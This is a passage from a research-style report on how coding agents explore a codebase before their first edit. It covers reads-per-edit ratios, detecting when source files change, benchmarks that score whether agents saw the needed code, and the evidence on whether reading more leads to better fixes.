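| Extra high | 25.2% | 15.4% | 1.6 |

Moving from high to medium effort hardly changed the ratio of reads to edits. This weakens the case that the March setting caused a large fall, although Opus 4.6 may have responded differently on longer work. In the same study, Opus 4.6 itself made about 2.5 reads per edit at high effort in a generic harness. That is closer to benvanik's March figures than to 6.6, so a ratio near 2 does not necessarily indicate a fault.

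The ratio did detect a sharp change in Claude's behaviour in these logs in mid-February, about three weeks before the first independent report of worse quality, which the analysis dates to 8 March. A team that monitored the ratio could have started investigating earlier. To find the cause, it would have needed to rerun the same tasks with the old and new models, settings and harness versions.

### When did the source code first change?

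All of these measures work only if the log shows when an edit happened. *PAUSE* (2026), a system that gives an agent a plan just before its first source edit, defines that edit as the first request to change one of the repository's source files through the harness's file editor. The harness can apply this rule before the edit takes effect, because the rule needs only the type of action and the file's path. But the rule misses edits that an agent makes with a shell command or a short Python program.

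Thupakula (2026), in *Before the First Edit?*, an audit from October 2026, separates five events that people can easily confuse:

- Assignment: the researchers choose a run to receive guidance.
- Eligibility: the agent makes a request that the rule covers.
- Trigger: the harness records that the rule has fired.
- Delivery: the plan reaches the agent.
- Source change: the contents of a source file change.

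Thupakula first examined the public records of PAUSE. In a harness called Pi, the rule never fired in 239 of 500 runs, yet 136 of those runs ended with a change to an existing Python file. In 128 of the 136, the agent had tried the editor on such a file and received an error. In 90, it then ran a shell command that appeared to write to the same file. On django-12308, for example, the editor rejected three requests, after which the agent ran two commands that replace text in a file.

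These records don't include the files' contents at each step, so a command that looks like an edit may have changed nothing. Thupakula could confirm a change around a particular command in only seven of the runs. In those, the agent had happened to print the same part of the file immediately before and after the command, and the text differed.

The definition of a source file also mattered. In 19 tasks from pytest, a Python testing tool, agents in SWE-agent used the editor to change files in the folder src/_pytest, but the rule didn't fire. It fired on all 19 tasks in OpenHands, which used a different definition. The SWE-agent version probably had a list of source folders that left out src/_pytest. Anyone relying on its records would conclude that these agents never edited a source file.

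### Comparing files before and after each action

To observe changes directly, Thupakula computed a hash of every Python file before and after each action. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a different hash means the contents have changed. Thupakula tested this on 39 prepared actions, 24 of which changed the source. Thupakula deliberately included awkward cases, so the results don't show how often each rule would fail in ordinary use.

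| Rule | Source changes caught, out of 24 | False alarms, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the editor only | 3 | 6 |
| Also watch for nine telltale pieces of command text | 9 | 9 |
| Treat every request as a possible edit | 24 | 15 |
| Compare hashes | 24 | 0 |

A command's reported success also didn't reliably show whether it had changed the file. One command reported an error after changing the file, and another succeeded but wrote back the same text. Comparing hashes avoids both mistakes, but it works only after the action has finished, so it's no use to a harness that has to intervene before the first change.

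Thupakula then used hashes to track an agent built on Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, a small model, through 76 runs on 19 tasks with short reference fixes. Only 15 runs, from seven tasks in three projects, changed any Python source, fewer than the target of 20 that Thupakula had set in advance. The plan arrived before the first change in all 15 runs, but the agent made each of those changes through the editor, so the experiment did not test first changes made through the shell.

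A change to the source was also weak evidence of progress. Only seven of the 15 runs passed the tests that Thupakula applied afterwards, and four left at least one file with invalid Python. One run cut a file from 662 lines to eight. Even the hashes miss changes to files in other languages and changes that a single command makes and then reverses.

Some newer agents make many of their edits without the editing tool. Badertdinov and Golubev found that GPT-5.5, in their generic harness, used the editing tool for only 0.5% of its edits and Python scripts for 69%. Counting only editing-tool calls would miss almost all of its edits. The same count would be fairly accurate for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, which used the built-in tool for 92.4% of its edits, so comparing the two agents by this count would be meaningless.

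Badertdinov and Golubev instead classify each command by its text and result. They tested their classifier on 500 actions, using labels that at least five of six language models agreed on. It matched 82.4% of the labels for the type of action and 77.0% of the labels for whether the target was a test file or other code. The sample deliberately included rare and ambiguous commands. Still, locating the first source edit depends on both labels, and one mistake early in a run can shift the result by many steps.

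### Replaying a run from before the edit

Even a perfect record of every change would leave open whether an edit was premature. To find out, a researcher could return to the moment before the edit and try something else. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, define the effect of replacing one action with another as

θ = E[Y(a′) − Y(a) | h].

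Here, h is everything that happened before the step, a is the action the agent took, a′ is the alternative, and Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. E is the average over possible continuations. In the nine-step example, a would be editing A at step 4 and a′ would be reading C. A researcher would restart the run after step 3 many times with each action and compare how often the runs succeed after each.

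In that example the difference might be close to zero, because the agent still passed the tests in the end. The early edit led to a failed test and a second edit to A, so a replay would need to compare step counts as well as success rates.

He and colleagues tried the method on 499 runs in which the agent only had to find the right files. The effects of individual steps were too weak to detect with an affordable number of replays. They also tested a cheaper alternative, asking a language model to read a whole run and judge which steps were at fault. The model's judgments shifted systematically when it was given later steps.

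A person reading the nine-step run could make the same mistake. The edit at step 4 looks careless once they know that the test failed because of C. It would be fairer to show them only the first three steps and the contents of A and B, and have them decide whether anything there pointed to C.

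## How can we tell whether an agent saw the code it needed?

To measure whether an agent read the right code, researchers list the code that a correct fix requires, then compare the list with what the agent opened. The order of the agent's actions doesn't show this.

### Needed code traced from the accepted fix

For *ContextBench*, published in February 2026, developers listed the code needed for 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. The tasks came from four existing benchmarks, and the researchers favoured those that few agents had solved or whose fixes changed many files or distant parts of a project.

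An annotator starts from the fix that the project accepted. From each piece of changed code, they follow the functions it calls, the classes it inherits from and the data that flows through it, and read the surrounding code. They then mark only the code someone would need to make the fix. An average task took about 40 minutes.

GPT-5 then tries to fix the issue five times, seeing only the marked code. If at least one attempt passes all the tests, the researchers accept the marked code as sufficient, and a second annotator removes whatever looks redundant. If all five fail, two more annotators trace the code independently, and each one's selection goes through the same five-attempt check. The three annotators then agree on a final version, so a task can enter the benchmark even if GPT-5 never solved it from the marked code. The final lists average about four files and 460 lines per task.

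The scoring compares three sets of code, whose items can be files, blocks (functions and classes) or lines. G is the needed code, S(t) is everything the agent has opened by its t-th reading step, and D is the code the agent declares essential just before it submits. |G| is the number of items in G.

- Recall is |D ∩ G| / |G|, the share of the needed code that the agent declared.
- Precision is |D ∩ G| / |D|, the share of the declared code that was needed.
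- Efficiency is (1/T) · Σ |S(t) ∩ G| / |G|, summed over all T reading steps. It is higher if the agent finds the needed code early.
- Redundancy is the average of |C(t) ∩ S(t − 1)| / |C(t)| from the second reading step on, where C(t) is what the agent opens at step t. It is higher if the agent keeps reopening the same code.
- Usage drop is 1 − |D ∩ G| / |S(T) ∩ G|, the share of the needed code that the agent opened but then left out of its declaration.

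Suppose a fix needs 100 lines. The agent opens 80 of them, then declares 60 of those 80 along with 140 lines the fix doesn't need. Its recall is 60/100 = 0.6, its precision is 60/200 = 0.3, and its usage drop is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25.

Four models attempted 500 of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that offers little more than shell commands.

| Model | File recall | Line recall | Line precision | Efficiency | Redundancy | Tasks resolved |
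|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 0.591 | 0.487 | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.720 | 0.588 | 0.374 | 0.658 | 0.708 | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.587 | 0.313 | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.558 | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 0.660 | 0.404 | 0.485 | 0.616 | 0.672 | 40.2% |

Recall is lower for lines than for files, and the gap is widest for Gemini. Gemini read about 200 lines per task (its average number of reading steps multiplied by the average lines per step), less than half of the 460 lines on an average list. GPT-5 read about 700. The paper concludes that models favour recall over precision, but for lines, this is true only of GPT-5 and Sonnet.

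Recall is based on what the agent declares, so code it read but didn't declare counts as missing. The scores can therefore understate what the agents saw, especially for Gemini and Devstral, which had the largest usage drops.

GPT-5's line recall was 0.606 in mini-SWE-agent and ranged from 0.461 to 0.584 in four harnesses that were more elaborate, so their extra search tools didn't help GPT-5 find more of the needed lines.

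A task from Requests, a Python library for web requests, shows why line recall matters. Setting a header to None should have removed it, but the library sent the word "None" instead. An agent called Prometheus opened the file containing the class that stores headers and read two of the class's methods, but not the one that creates a new object of that class. Its fix passed that method a kind of input the method couldn't handle, and 26 tests failed. File recall would still count the file as found because the agent had opened it.

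### The hindsight objection

ContextBench's annotators knew the answer before they decided what code was needed. An agent starts from an issue report and has to read some code just to rule it out, which lowers its precision even if that was a sensible way to search. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), another benchmark for finding code, uses the share of unlisted code only as a diagnostic, because useful files that nobody has judged would otherwise count as waste.

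A list traced from one fix may also omit code that a different fix would need. ContextBench checked this on 82 tasks that each had at least two test-passing fixes, tracing the needed code separately from each fix. It then divided the amount of code that appeared in both lists by the amount that appeared in at least one. The average was 0.95, so two lists of 100 lines would share about 97.

This is weaker support than it seems. The 82 tasks are only 7% of the benchmark, and the researchers chose fixes that behaved the same but were written differently. Such fixes may well change the same functions, so tracing from them would lead to the same code. The result doesn't show what happens when one fix changes a function and another changes its caller. Such differences seem common, since most of the test-passing fixes that Majgaonkar and colleagues studied did not change every function that the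 developers had changed.

A list of needed code traced from an accepted fix also leaves out whatever the fix's developers overlooked. Django's fix for floatformat crashed on some zeros, so tracing it would show only the code its developers relied on, and that code wasn't enough to make the change safely.

GPT-5's attempts are an imperfect test of whether the marked code is sufficient. GPT-5 might fill a gap in the marked code from memory. Chen and colleagues found clear signs that models remember many tasks from SWE-bench Verified, one of ContextBench's sources. The test suite may also accept a bad fix. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, the research organisation METR found that project managers would reject about half of the fixes that automated grading had accepted.

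A successful attempt also doesn't show that all the marked code was necessary. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) tested how much of the surrounding code a model needs once it knows where to edit. On 70 tasks whose fixes span several files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 19 when it saw the whole of each file to be changed and 25 when it saw mainly the parts that needed editing.

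The difference could be chance (p = 0.07), and an identical rerun of the shorter version resolved 23. The shorter version also showed where to edit. But the test showed no sign that the rest of those files helped. Sonnet couldn't run code or look anything up, so an agent that has to find the right place to edit may need more. Low recall against a traced list could therefore mean that the agent missed something important, or that the list includes code that helps people understand the fix but isn't needed to write it.

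### Needed code taken from successful agents

*SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) derived the needed code from runs in which agents had solved the task, rather than tracing it from a single fix. The benchmark has 848 issues from 203 repositories in ten languages. Each issue had at least two successful runs, by models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6.

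The researchers first keep only the lines that agents read in every successful run. If one agent read lines 40 to 80 of a file and another read lines 60 to 100, the researchers keep lines 60 to 80. A language model then adds back some code that seems essential but that only some agents read, and the researchers check the result by hand.

The agent under test receives an issue and a repository, and returns up to five regions in order of relevance. Each region is a range of lines in one file. The agent doesn't write a fix.

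One score rewards agents for putting useful regions first. A region that adds g needed lines earns g / log₂(i + 2) points, where i is its position, counting from zero. Twenty needed lines earn 20 points in first place, about 12.6 in second and 10 in third. Scoring stops before the regions exceed a budget, usually 500 lines, and the total is divided by the highest total possible for the needed code within that budget.

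The table gives other scores for some of the systems tested. All the agents used GPT-5.4, even Claude Code. The last column shows how many of 150 issues a separate repair agent fixed when it could see only the returned regions.

| System | Needed files found | Line precision | Line recall | Issues fixed from the regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.667 | 0.598 | 0.154 | 48.0% |
| Codex | 0.649 | 0.523 | 0.194 | 50.3% |
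| OpenHands | 0.645 | 0.489 | 0.179 | 47.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.640 | 0.530 | 0.151 | 50.0% |
| AweAgent | 0.682 | 0.577 | 0.140 | 41.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.280 | 0.680 | 0.233 | 44.7% |
| CoSIL | 0.544 | 0.581 | 0.788 | 59.3% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.079 | 0.055 | 0.021 | 12.7% |
| The needed code itself | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 59.7% |

The five general-purpose agents at the top found about two thirds of the needed files but returned only 14% to 19% of the needed lines. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they ran mini-SWE-agent with six models. It returned 5.2% of the needed lines with Gemini 3 Pro and 18.5% with GPT-5.4-mini, with GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.7 in between.

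The Decoder reported that agents cover only 14 to 19 percent of the lines that matter, but the score counts only the lines in the five regions an agent returns. The agent may have read a whole file and returned only the function that looked faulty. The code counted as needed is also long, averaging 1,578 lines per issue, more than three times ContextBench's average. This is likely in part because a whole file could count as needed if every successful agent opened it.

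The repair results also suggest that much of this code was unnecessary. The general-purpose agents' regions contained fewer than a fifth of the needed lines but led to fixes for 41% to 50% of the issues, compared with 59.7% for the full set. Memorization explains little of this, because random regions led to fixes for only 4.7%.

CoSIL, a research system built to find faulty code, had by far the highest line recall among the agents. Zhang and colleagues credit its search through a graph of the code. But in the one issue they describe in detail, CoSIL reached a line recall of 0.81 by returning five whole files, and nearly all of that code was irrelevant. So high recall can come from returning a lot of code as well as from searching well.

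The needed code for that issue also seems to include stray lines. A function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, multiplied two numbers whose product was too large to store correctly. The needed code is 26 lines: lines 850 to 870 of the file with the function, and five lines of a test file. Eight of the nine agents returned a region that stopped at line 859, which suggests that the function ends there. If so, 11 of the 26 "needed" lines lie outside the function, perhaps because successful agents had printed lines past its end. Claude Code returned the whole function and the relevant part of the test file, but scored only 0.58.

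Deriving the list from agents' runs could also favour agents that search like the ones that produced those runs. GPT-5.4 supplied some of the successful runs and also powered all the agents in the table. In the researchers' comparison of models, the two from OpenAI scored best, which is what such a bias would produce. But Gemini 3 Pro also supplied successful runs and had the lowest line recall of the six, so the bias can't explain the whole ranking. Measuring it would require new lists that leave out all runs by the model under test.

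Because the benchmark uses only solved issues, it leaves out any issue for which no agent, or only one, found the code needed to solve it. Failure to find code may matter most on those issues.

### Asking an agent what it has learned

In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 16,758 agent trajectories with the reference fixes, looking separately at what the agents searched, read and edited. They concluded that failing to find the right code was not the main reason capable models failed. Measuring what an agent understood would therefore be more useful than recording what it opened.

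In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) tried to measure how well agents understand a codebase by asking them to describe it as they explored. Sapunov wrote a program that generates Python projects of 27 to 30 files. The files have names such as mod_a.py, so an agent can't rely on helpful names or on memories of a famous project.

An agent can take up to 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching for a word. After every three, the harness prompts it to write down which parts of the project depend on which, how confident it is, and what it hasn't explored, which doesn't count as an action. About a third of the dependencies don't appear in import statements, such as when a settings file lists the modules that the program loads when it starts.

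Sapunov compared each agent's final description with the true dependencies. The combined score, F1, is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. These are averages from three projects, with one run on each:

| Model | Files opened | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15 | 0.782 | 0.597 | 0.676 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0.983 | 0.502 | 0.664 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 | 0.642 | 0.373 | 0.470 |
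| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 0.764 | 0.212 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 1.000 | 0.138 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 0.897 | 0.080 | 0.147 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened only one more file than Gemini 3 Flash, but its description was far more complete. Giving a model all the files at once didn't always improve its description. GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.676 to 0.457, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 0.469 to 0.696.

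The repeated questions also revealed changes that a single test at the end would miss. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the project fairly well after nine actions, then left out 12 correct dependencies the next time it was asked. It may have lost track of them, or it may have treated the question as a request for a fresh summary. Sapunov acknowledges that a model's written answer may not include all the information it has.

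Asking the questions also changed what the agents learned. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.676 when its earlier answers stayed in the conversation, 0.538 when Sapunov asked only at the end, and 0.464 when the harness removed each answer after recording it. The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Of the 40 incorrect dependencies that Gemini 2.5 Flash reported, only two were made up, and 45% came from confusion over how to label dependencies. A clearer prompt raised its score by 0.141.

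Sapunov calls these results preliminary. They come from one type of program, and the agents never had to change it. A low score also doesn't show that an agent knew too little for a particular edit, because someone can make a good local fix without being able to describe the whole project, as Koenemann and Robertson's experts did.

### Recall at the first edit

ContextBench and SWE-Explore can't show whether an agent found the needed code before or after it started editing. In the earlier nine-step run, the agent reads A and B, edits A, sees a test fail and only then reads C. The correct fix needs A and C. The agent's recall is 1/2 = 0.5 at the first edit, when it has read A but not C, and 2/2 = 1.0 by the end of the run.

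The table also includes the two variations on that run. It counts every file the agent read, even if the agent would not have declared it.

| Measure | Original run | Reads C first | Reads three irrelevant files first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall over the whole run | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Efficiency | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Recall at the first edit | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Precision at the first edit | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.2 |

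Recall at the first edit shows which run was well informed, and reading irrelevant files doesn't raise recall. Efficiency is the same for the first two runs because both agents read A, B and C in the same order, and the metric doesn't take edits into account. An agent could still get perfect recall by opening every file, so precision matters too.

*StateTape* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured recall, the share of the needed text that was in the agent's prompt, just before edits in real runs. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 worked on 48 tasks that each took a project from one version to the next. Across 403 points, one before each burst of edits, the prompt held an average of 41.5% of the needed text. Most of the missing text was code connected to the code about to change, such as functions that call it, rather than that code itself.

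This suggests that agents often edit without seeing related code. It doesn't suggest that they lacked 58.5% of the information they needed for each edit. Yu and colleagues formally define the needed text as the smallest amount that would be enough to finish the whole task from that point. By this definition, an agent that reads only what it needs for its next edit would score poorly even if well prepared for each one. In a separate test, the same agent and model resolved 58.3% of these tasks, so gaps of this size don't always prevent success.

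Yu and colleagues count what is in the prompt when the agent makes the edit, which can be less than the agent has read if the harness has summarised earlier text. Sam-Bodden tested how much a summary preserves by asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 questions about the behaviour of 15 classes. The model answered 27 of 45 correctly from the source code but only 4 from a summary, even when it had written the summary itself. Counting everything the agent has opened would therefore overstate what it can use.

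The calculation also requires knowing when the agent made its first edit, and Thupakula found that public trajectories don't always show this. If the agent opened needed code during the period when the first edit might have happened, the calculation could give more than one value for recall at that edit.

An agent that remembers Django may know what a function does without opening it, so its recall score could be low even though it knows enough. Running the same agent on a disguised version of the repository, as Chen and colleagues did, would show whether it reads more of the needed code when the names are unfamiliar.

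Even an accurate score doesn't show whether the agent had reason to look further before editing. It clearly did in django-11138, one of the failures *ContextBench* describes. The bug was that Django ignored a time-zone setting in projects with several databases. The agent searched for a function that only MySQL uses, which led it to the MySQL code, and it changed only that code. Yet it had seen in a folder listing that Django also had code for SQLite and Oracle, and its own test script had reproduced the bug in SQLite.

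## Does reading more before editing lead to better fixes?

Coding agents that read more before their first edit tend to resolve more tasks. The reading itself may help, or stronger models may simply read more before editing. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to keep the model and task the same and change only the information the agent has when it edits.

### Agents that edit later resolve more tasks

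In April 2026, Mehtiyev and Assunção published a comparison of 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents built from eight harnesses and 14 models. Sixteen of the agents attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the other three attempted at least 443. Each agent had one try at each task. Of the 500 tasks, 29 were solved by every agent, 55 by none, and the other 416 by some but not all.

The researchers averaged three habits separately over each agent's runs, then compared the averages with the agents' resolve rates by rank correlation. A correlation of +1 would mean that sorting the agents by a habit gives the same order as sorting them by resolve rate, and −1 would mean the reverse order.

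| Habit | Rank correlation with resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Step of the first edit | +0.68 |
| Share of the first ten steps spent editing | −0.78 |
| Share of the run spent on tests and other checks | +0.50 |

Claude 3 Opus, which edited immediately, resolved 15.1% of the tasks. An agent with Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit at step 9.4 on average and resolved more than 78%. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitoring system could flag early editing in the first ten steps of a run, before the agent wastes much computation. But their correlations compare different agents. Someone monitoring a single agent would need to know whether its early-editing runs fail more often than its other runs, which these correlations don't show.

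### Why the correlation can't show that waiting helps

The correlations use only 19 data points, one per agent, regardless of how many runs each agent had. The agents at the two ends also differ in much more than timing. Claude Opus 4.5 is several generations newer than Claude 3 Opus and would probably resolve more tasks even if it had to edit at the first step. The training that made it better at writing code may also have taught it to read more before editing, in which case reading more and resolving more tasks would correlate even if the extra reading made no difference.

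Other results in the study suggest that the model strongly affects the resolve rate. Changing the model inside SWE-agent moved the rate by up to 51.5 percentage points, while moving Claude 4 Sonnet from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised it by only 3.8. In OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet started editing at about step 9.5, slightly later than the Opus agent, but resolved 70.4%, so timing can't explain the gap between those two. The four agents with the lowest resolve rates all combined SWE-agent with older models, and a few such agents can strongly affect a correlation across 19 agents.

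*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) allows a rough comparison with the model held fixed. Ma, Wang and colleagues asked four models to add functions to Python libraries. Each model worked in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, which provided only shell commands, and OpenCode, which provided separate tools for reading, searching and editing. The table shows how many lines of source code the model viewed per request and how many requests it resolved.

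| Model | Lines viewed, mini-SWE-agent | Resolved | Lines viewed, OpenCode | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,150 | 48.8% | 479 | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1,267 | 66.4% | 1,098 | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 680 | 27.7% | 576 | 30.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,104 | 44.3% | 900 | 44.3% |

Among the models, DeepSeek viewed a lot of code and resolved the most requests, while Qwen viewed little and resolved the fewest, which resembles the pattern among the 19 agents. But every model viewed more lines in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, and only GPT-5.6 Terra resolved more requests in mini-SWE-agent, gaining 4.3 points while viewing more than twice as many lines. The advantage of reading more therefore largely disappears when the model stays the same. This evidence is also weak, because the harnesses differ in other ways and the line counts include what the model read after its first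 edit.

### Failed runs are both longer and shorter

Exploration makes a run longer, so comparing the lengths of successful and failed runs might offer some evidence of whether it helps. Majgaonkar and colleagues reported that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção later found that failed runs were longer for all 19 of their agents, by 14.0% to 111.9%.

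Comparing different agents on the same task reversed the result. Across the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 263 of these tasks, or 63%.

Both results can be true at once, as a made-up example with two agents and three tasks shows:

| Task | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
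| Easy | 40 steps, solved | 30 steps, solved |
| Medium | 50 steps, solved | 40 steps, failed |
| Hard | 60 steps, failed | 50 steps, failed |

The stronger agent averages 45 steps when it succeeds and 60 when it fails. The weaker agent takes 30 when it succeeds and averages 45 when it fails. Each agent's failures are longer than its successes because it fails on harder tasks, which take more steps. But the stronger agent takes more steps on every task, so on the medium task it succeeded in 50 steps while the weaker agent failed after 40. A harness that ended every run at 45 steps because long runs tend to fail would have stopped the stronger agent five steps before it solved the medium task.

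The agents didn't seem to adapt their habits to the task either. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared six agents across reference fixes of different sizes, and neither the timing of the first edit nor the share of steps spent on checks changed much with size. The strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on checks at every size, and the weak ones spent 12% to 19%. The researchers conclude that agents follow a fixed strategy and can't judge how complex a task is.

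The plot doesn't fully support that conclusion. An agent doesn't know at the start how long the fix will be, and length is a poor guide to how much reading a task needs, since a one-line fix can be hard to find. An agent that read more whenever the cause was hard to find could still produce a flat line on a plot of fix size. The models are also old by now, with the newest dating from 2025. OpenHands's advantage over SWE-agent had already shrunk from 19.4 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.8 with Claude 4 Sonnet, so other relationships in the data may have changed since.

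### Hiding code from the agent

Zhang and colleagues came closer to a causal test with SWE-Explore, the benchmark that derives the needed code for each issue from successful runs. They gave a repair agent all, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the needed regions. They replaced everything else in those files with blank lines, which kept the line numbers correct, and hid all other files. In a second version, they replaced the missing regions with random code from elsewhere in the project to keep the total amount of code the same.

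The experiment used 150 easier issues and 150 harder ones, with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each model attempted the same issues under every condition, so differences in model ability can't explain the results.

On the easier issues, the resolve rate stayed low when the agent could see no more than half of the needed regions, then jumped as that share rose from half to three-quarters. Zhang and colleagues infer that a fix usually depends on several pieces of code together. For example, if a fix needs two particular regions out of four and an experimenter reveals regions at random, the agent never has both with one region visible, has both one time in six with two visible, and has both half the time with three visible. The chance of having both therefore rises slowly at first and faster later, even though each region is equally likely to appear.

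This seems to conflict with the benchmark's other repair results. The general-purpose agents returned less than a fifth of the needed lines, yet those lines were enough to fix 41% to 50% of the issues. But the agents did much better by region, returning code that overlapped with 51% to 53% of the needed regions. They also selected code for relevance, whereas the experiment removed regions regardless of their importance.

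Extra code did much less harm than missing code. Once the agent had 75% of the needed regions, filling the gap with irrelevant code made almost no difference. When it had none of them, irrelevant code lowered the resolve rate by 7 to 9 points. *CausalRepair* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a different kind of system, a program that repairs Java bugs and normally sees only the parts of a failing test that bear on the failure. The program fixed 38.3% fewer bugs when it saw just the failing line and the error message, and 10.0% fewer when it saw the whole test.

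The Decoder drew the lesson "Filter less, read more" from the SWE-Explore results. That is reasonable advice for an agent that would otherwise miss something important, but showing more of the needed code changed the resolve rate much less on harder issues than on easier ones, presumably because the models couldn't write the harder fixes anyway. On the easier issues, the resolve rate was lower with a quarter of the needed code than with none, especially for GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues suspect that with no code to read, the model relied on its memory of the project, and that a fragment of the code interfered with that recall.

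The agent in this experiment also couldn't search for the missing code. In ordinary use, an agent that edits after seeing only half of the code it needs can run a test, see it fail and search again. The results show that an agent has to see enough of the code before it finishes, but not that it has to see it before its first edit.

### Finding the right file and fixing the wrong thing

Of the 55 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, 12 needed only a short fix in a single file. The people who screened these 12 tasks for SWE-bench Verified estimated that an engineer would need less than 15 minutes for four of them and less than an hour for the rest. The best agents found the right file every time, but according to Mehtiyev and Assunção, they mostly misjudged where in the design the fault was.

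The clearest case is matplotlib-23476, where each save and reload doubled a figure's resolution. On a high-density screen, matplotlib displays the figure at twice the resolution the user chose and keeps the user's setting in an attribute called _original_dpi. If the user chose 100 dots per inch, the working resolution becomes 200 and _original_dpi remains 100.

When the user saves the figure, Python calls a method named \_\_getstate\_\_ to collect the data for the file. This method included the working value, 200. When loading the file, matplotlib treated 200 as the user's own setting and doubled it to 400. A second save and reload doubled it to 800, and after n rounds the value was 100 × 2ⁿ⁺¹.

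The reference fix restores the original value first. Matplotlib's *GitHub statistics for 3.5.3 (Aug 10, 2022)* (2022) lists it as "FIX: reset to original DPI in getstate".

The best agent spent 61 steps on the task. It found figure.py, the file with the faulty method, but changed the display code so that the resolution no longer doubled. Matplotlib doubles the resolution on purpose, and the only bug was that it saved the doubled value. Reading more of the display code wouldn't have corrected the agent's mistake and might have reinforced it. The agent needed to check whether matplotlib saves the original or the doubled value.

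Agents made similar mistakes in the other tasks. In django-11477, the agent changed the code that calls a function, while the developers had changed the function itself. In django-14792, it changed the code that uses a value instead of the code that produces it. In django-10999, it followed the fix proposed in the issue report, but the developers had redesigned that part of the code.

Some of these failures could still come from too little reading. Mehtiyev and Assunção recorded whether the agent found the right file, but an agent can open a long file without reading the relevant method. The tests may also explain some of the failures. Fixes for the 12 tasks had to make an average of 2.42 failing tests pass, compared with 1.24 for 25 tasks that had equally short fixes and that every agent solved. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in most of the often-failed tasks it examined, so the tests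 for a few of the 12 may have rejected good fixes.

The benchmark *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests more broadly whether models understand a project when nobody has pointed them to a bug. It uses 500 questions that developers asked on GitHub about 50 projects, all started since 2024. Twenty models answered the questions using Claude Code, which let them search the project. A language model then graded each answer against a checklist of facts taken from the answer that the developers had accepted. GPT-5.2 scored highest, with 62.7%.

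Yang and colleagues took the answers by GPT-5.2, a Claude model and Gemini 3 Pro that scored below 60% and had another language model sort them by what went wrong. These are the averages for the three models:

| What went wrong | Share of poor answers |
|---|---|
| Found the code but misinterpreted it | 32.7% |
| Gave a vague or incomplete explanation | 28.2% |
| Didn't find the relevant files | 18.9% |
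| Proposed code changes instead of explaining | 15.8% |
| Referred to things that don't exist | 3.7% |

Misinterpretation was therefore a more common problem than failing to find the files. The Claude model misinterpreted code in 43% of its poor answers, while GPT-5.2's most common fault was a vague explanation. The categories aren't entirely reliable, though, because people checked only the answers in the fourth group, and a vague explanation may come from an agent that stopped reading too soon.

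Yang and colleagues call the fourth problem "edit bias", a tendency to propose changes before understanding the project. In their main example, a user of adk-python, a toolkit for building AI agents, asked for a setting to choose where the program saves its logs, because it kept crashing on Windows with a permissions error. GPT-5.2 explained at length how to add the setting. But the crash came from a line that creates a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. Windows allows programs to create these links only with special permission, so the program would have crashed in any folder. The project's maintainer recommended copying the file instead of linking to it.

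GPT-5.2 answered the question the user asked, so this could also be a case of taking a request too literally. Either way, it could have read the code that handles log locations carefully and still planned the new setting. To notice that the setting wouldn't help, it had to connect the error to the line that creates the link.

### The case for editing early

If agents can read the right code and still misunderstand it, they may learn more from a trial edit than from further reading. Running the changed program can reveal in seconds a wrong assumption that another hour of reading might not correct. Ko and colleagues saw human developers learn this way by inserting lines to print a value. If the project is under version control, the agent can also undo the edit with one command.

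On astropy-13579, a task from the 19-agent study, Kimi K2 read four files, then repeatedly edited the code and ran failing tests until one passed. The fix was correct, but a measure that penalises repeated edits would have lowered the run's score. The run took 32 steps, the same number as GPT-4's failed attempt at the task. Kimi K2 may have succeeded because of the reading it did first, or because it was better at using error messages.

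A simple calculation shows how strong the argument can be. Let r be the cost of reading everything relevant, c the cost of making an edit and testing it, and p the chance that an edit made now is correct. Assume that an edit made after full reading is always correct. Reading first then costs r + c. Editing first costs c, plus a further r + c if the edit turns out to be wrong, for an average of c + (1 − p)(r + c). Editing first is cheaper if

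p > c / (r + c).

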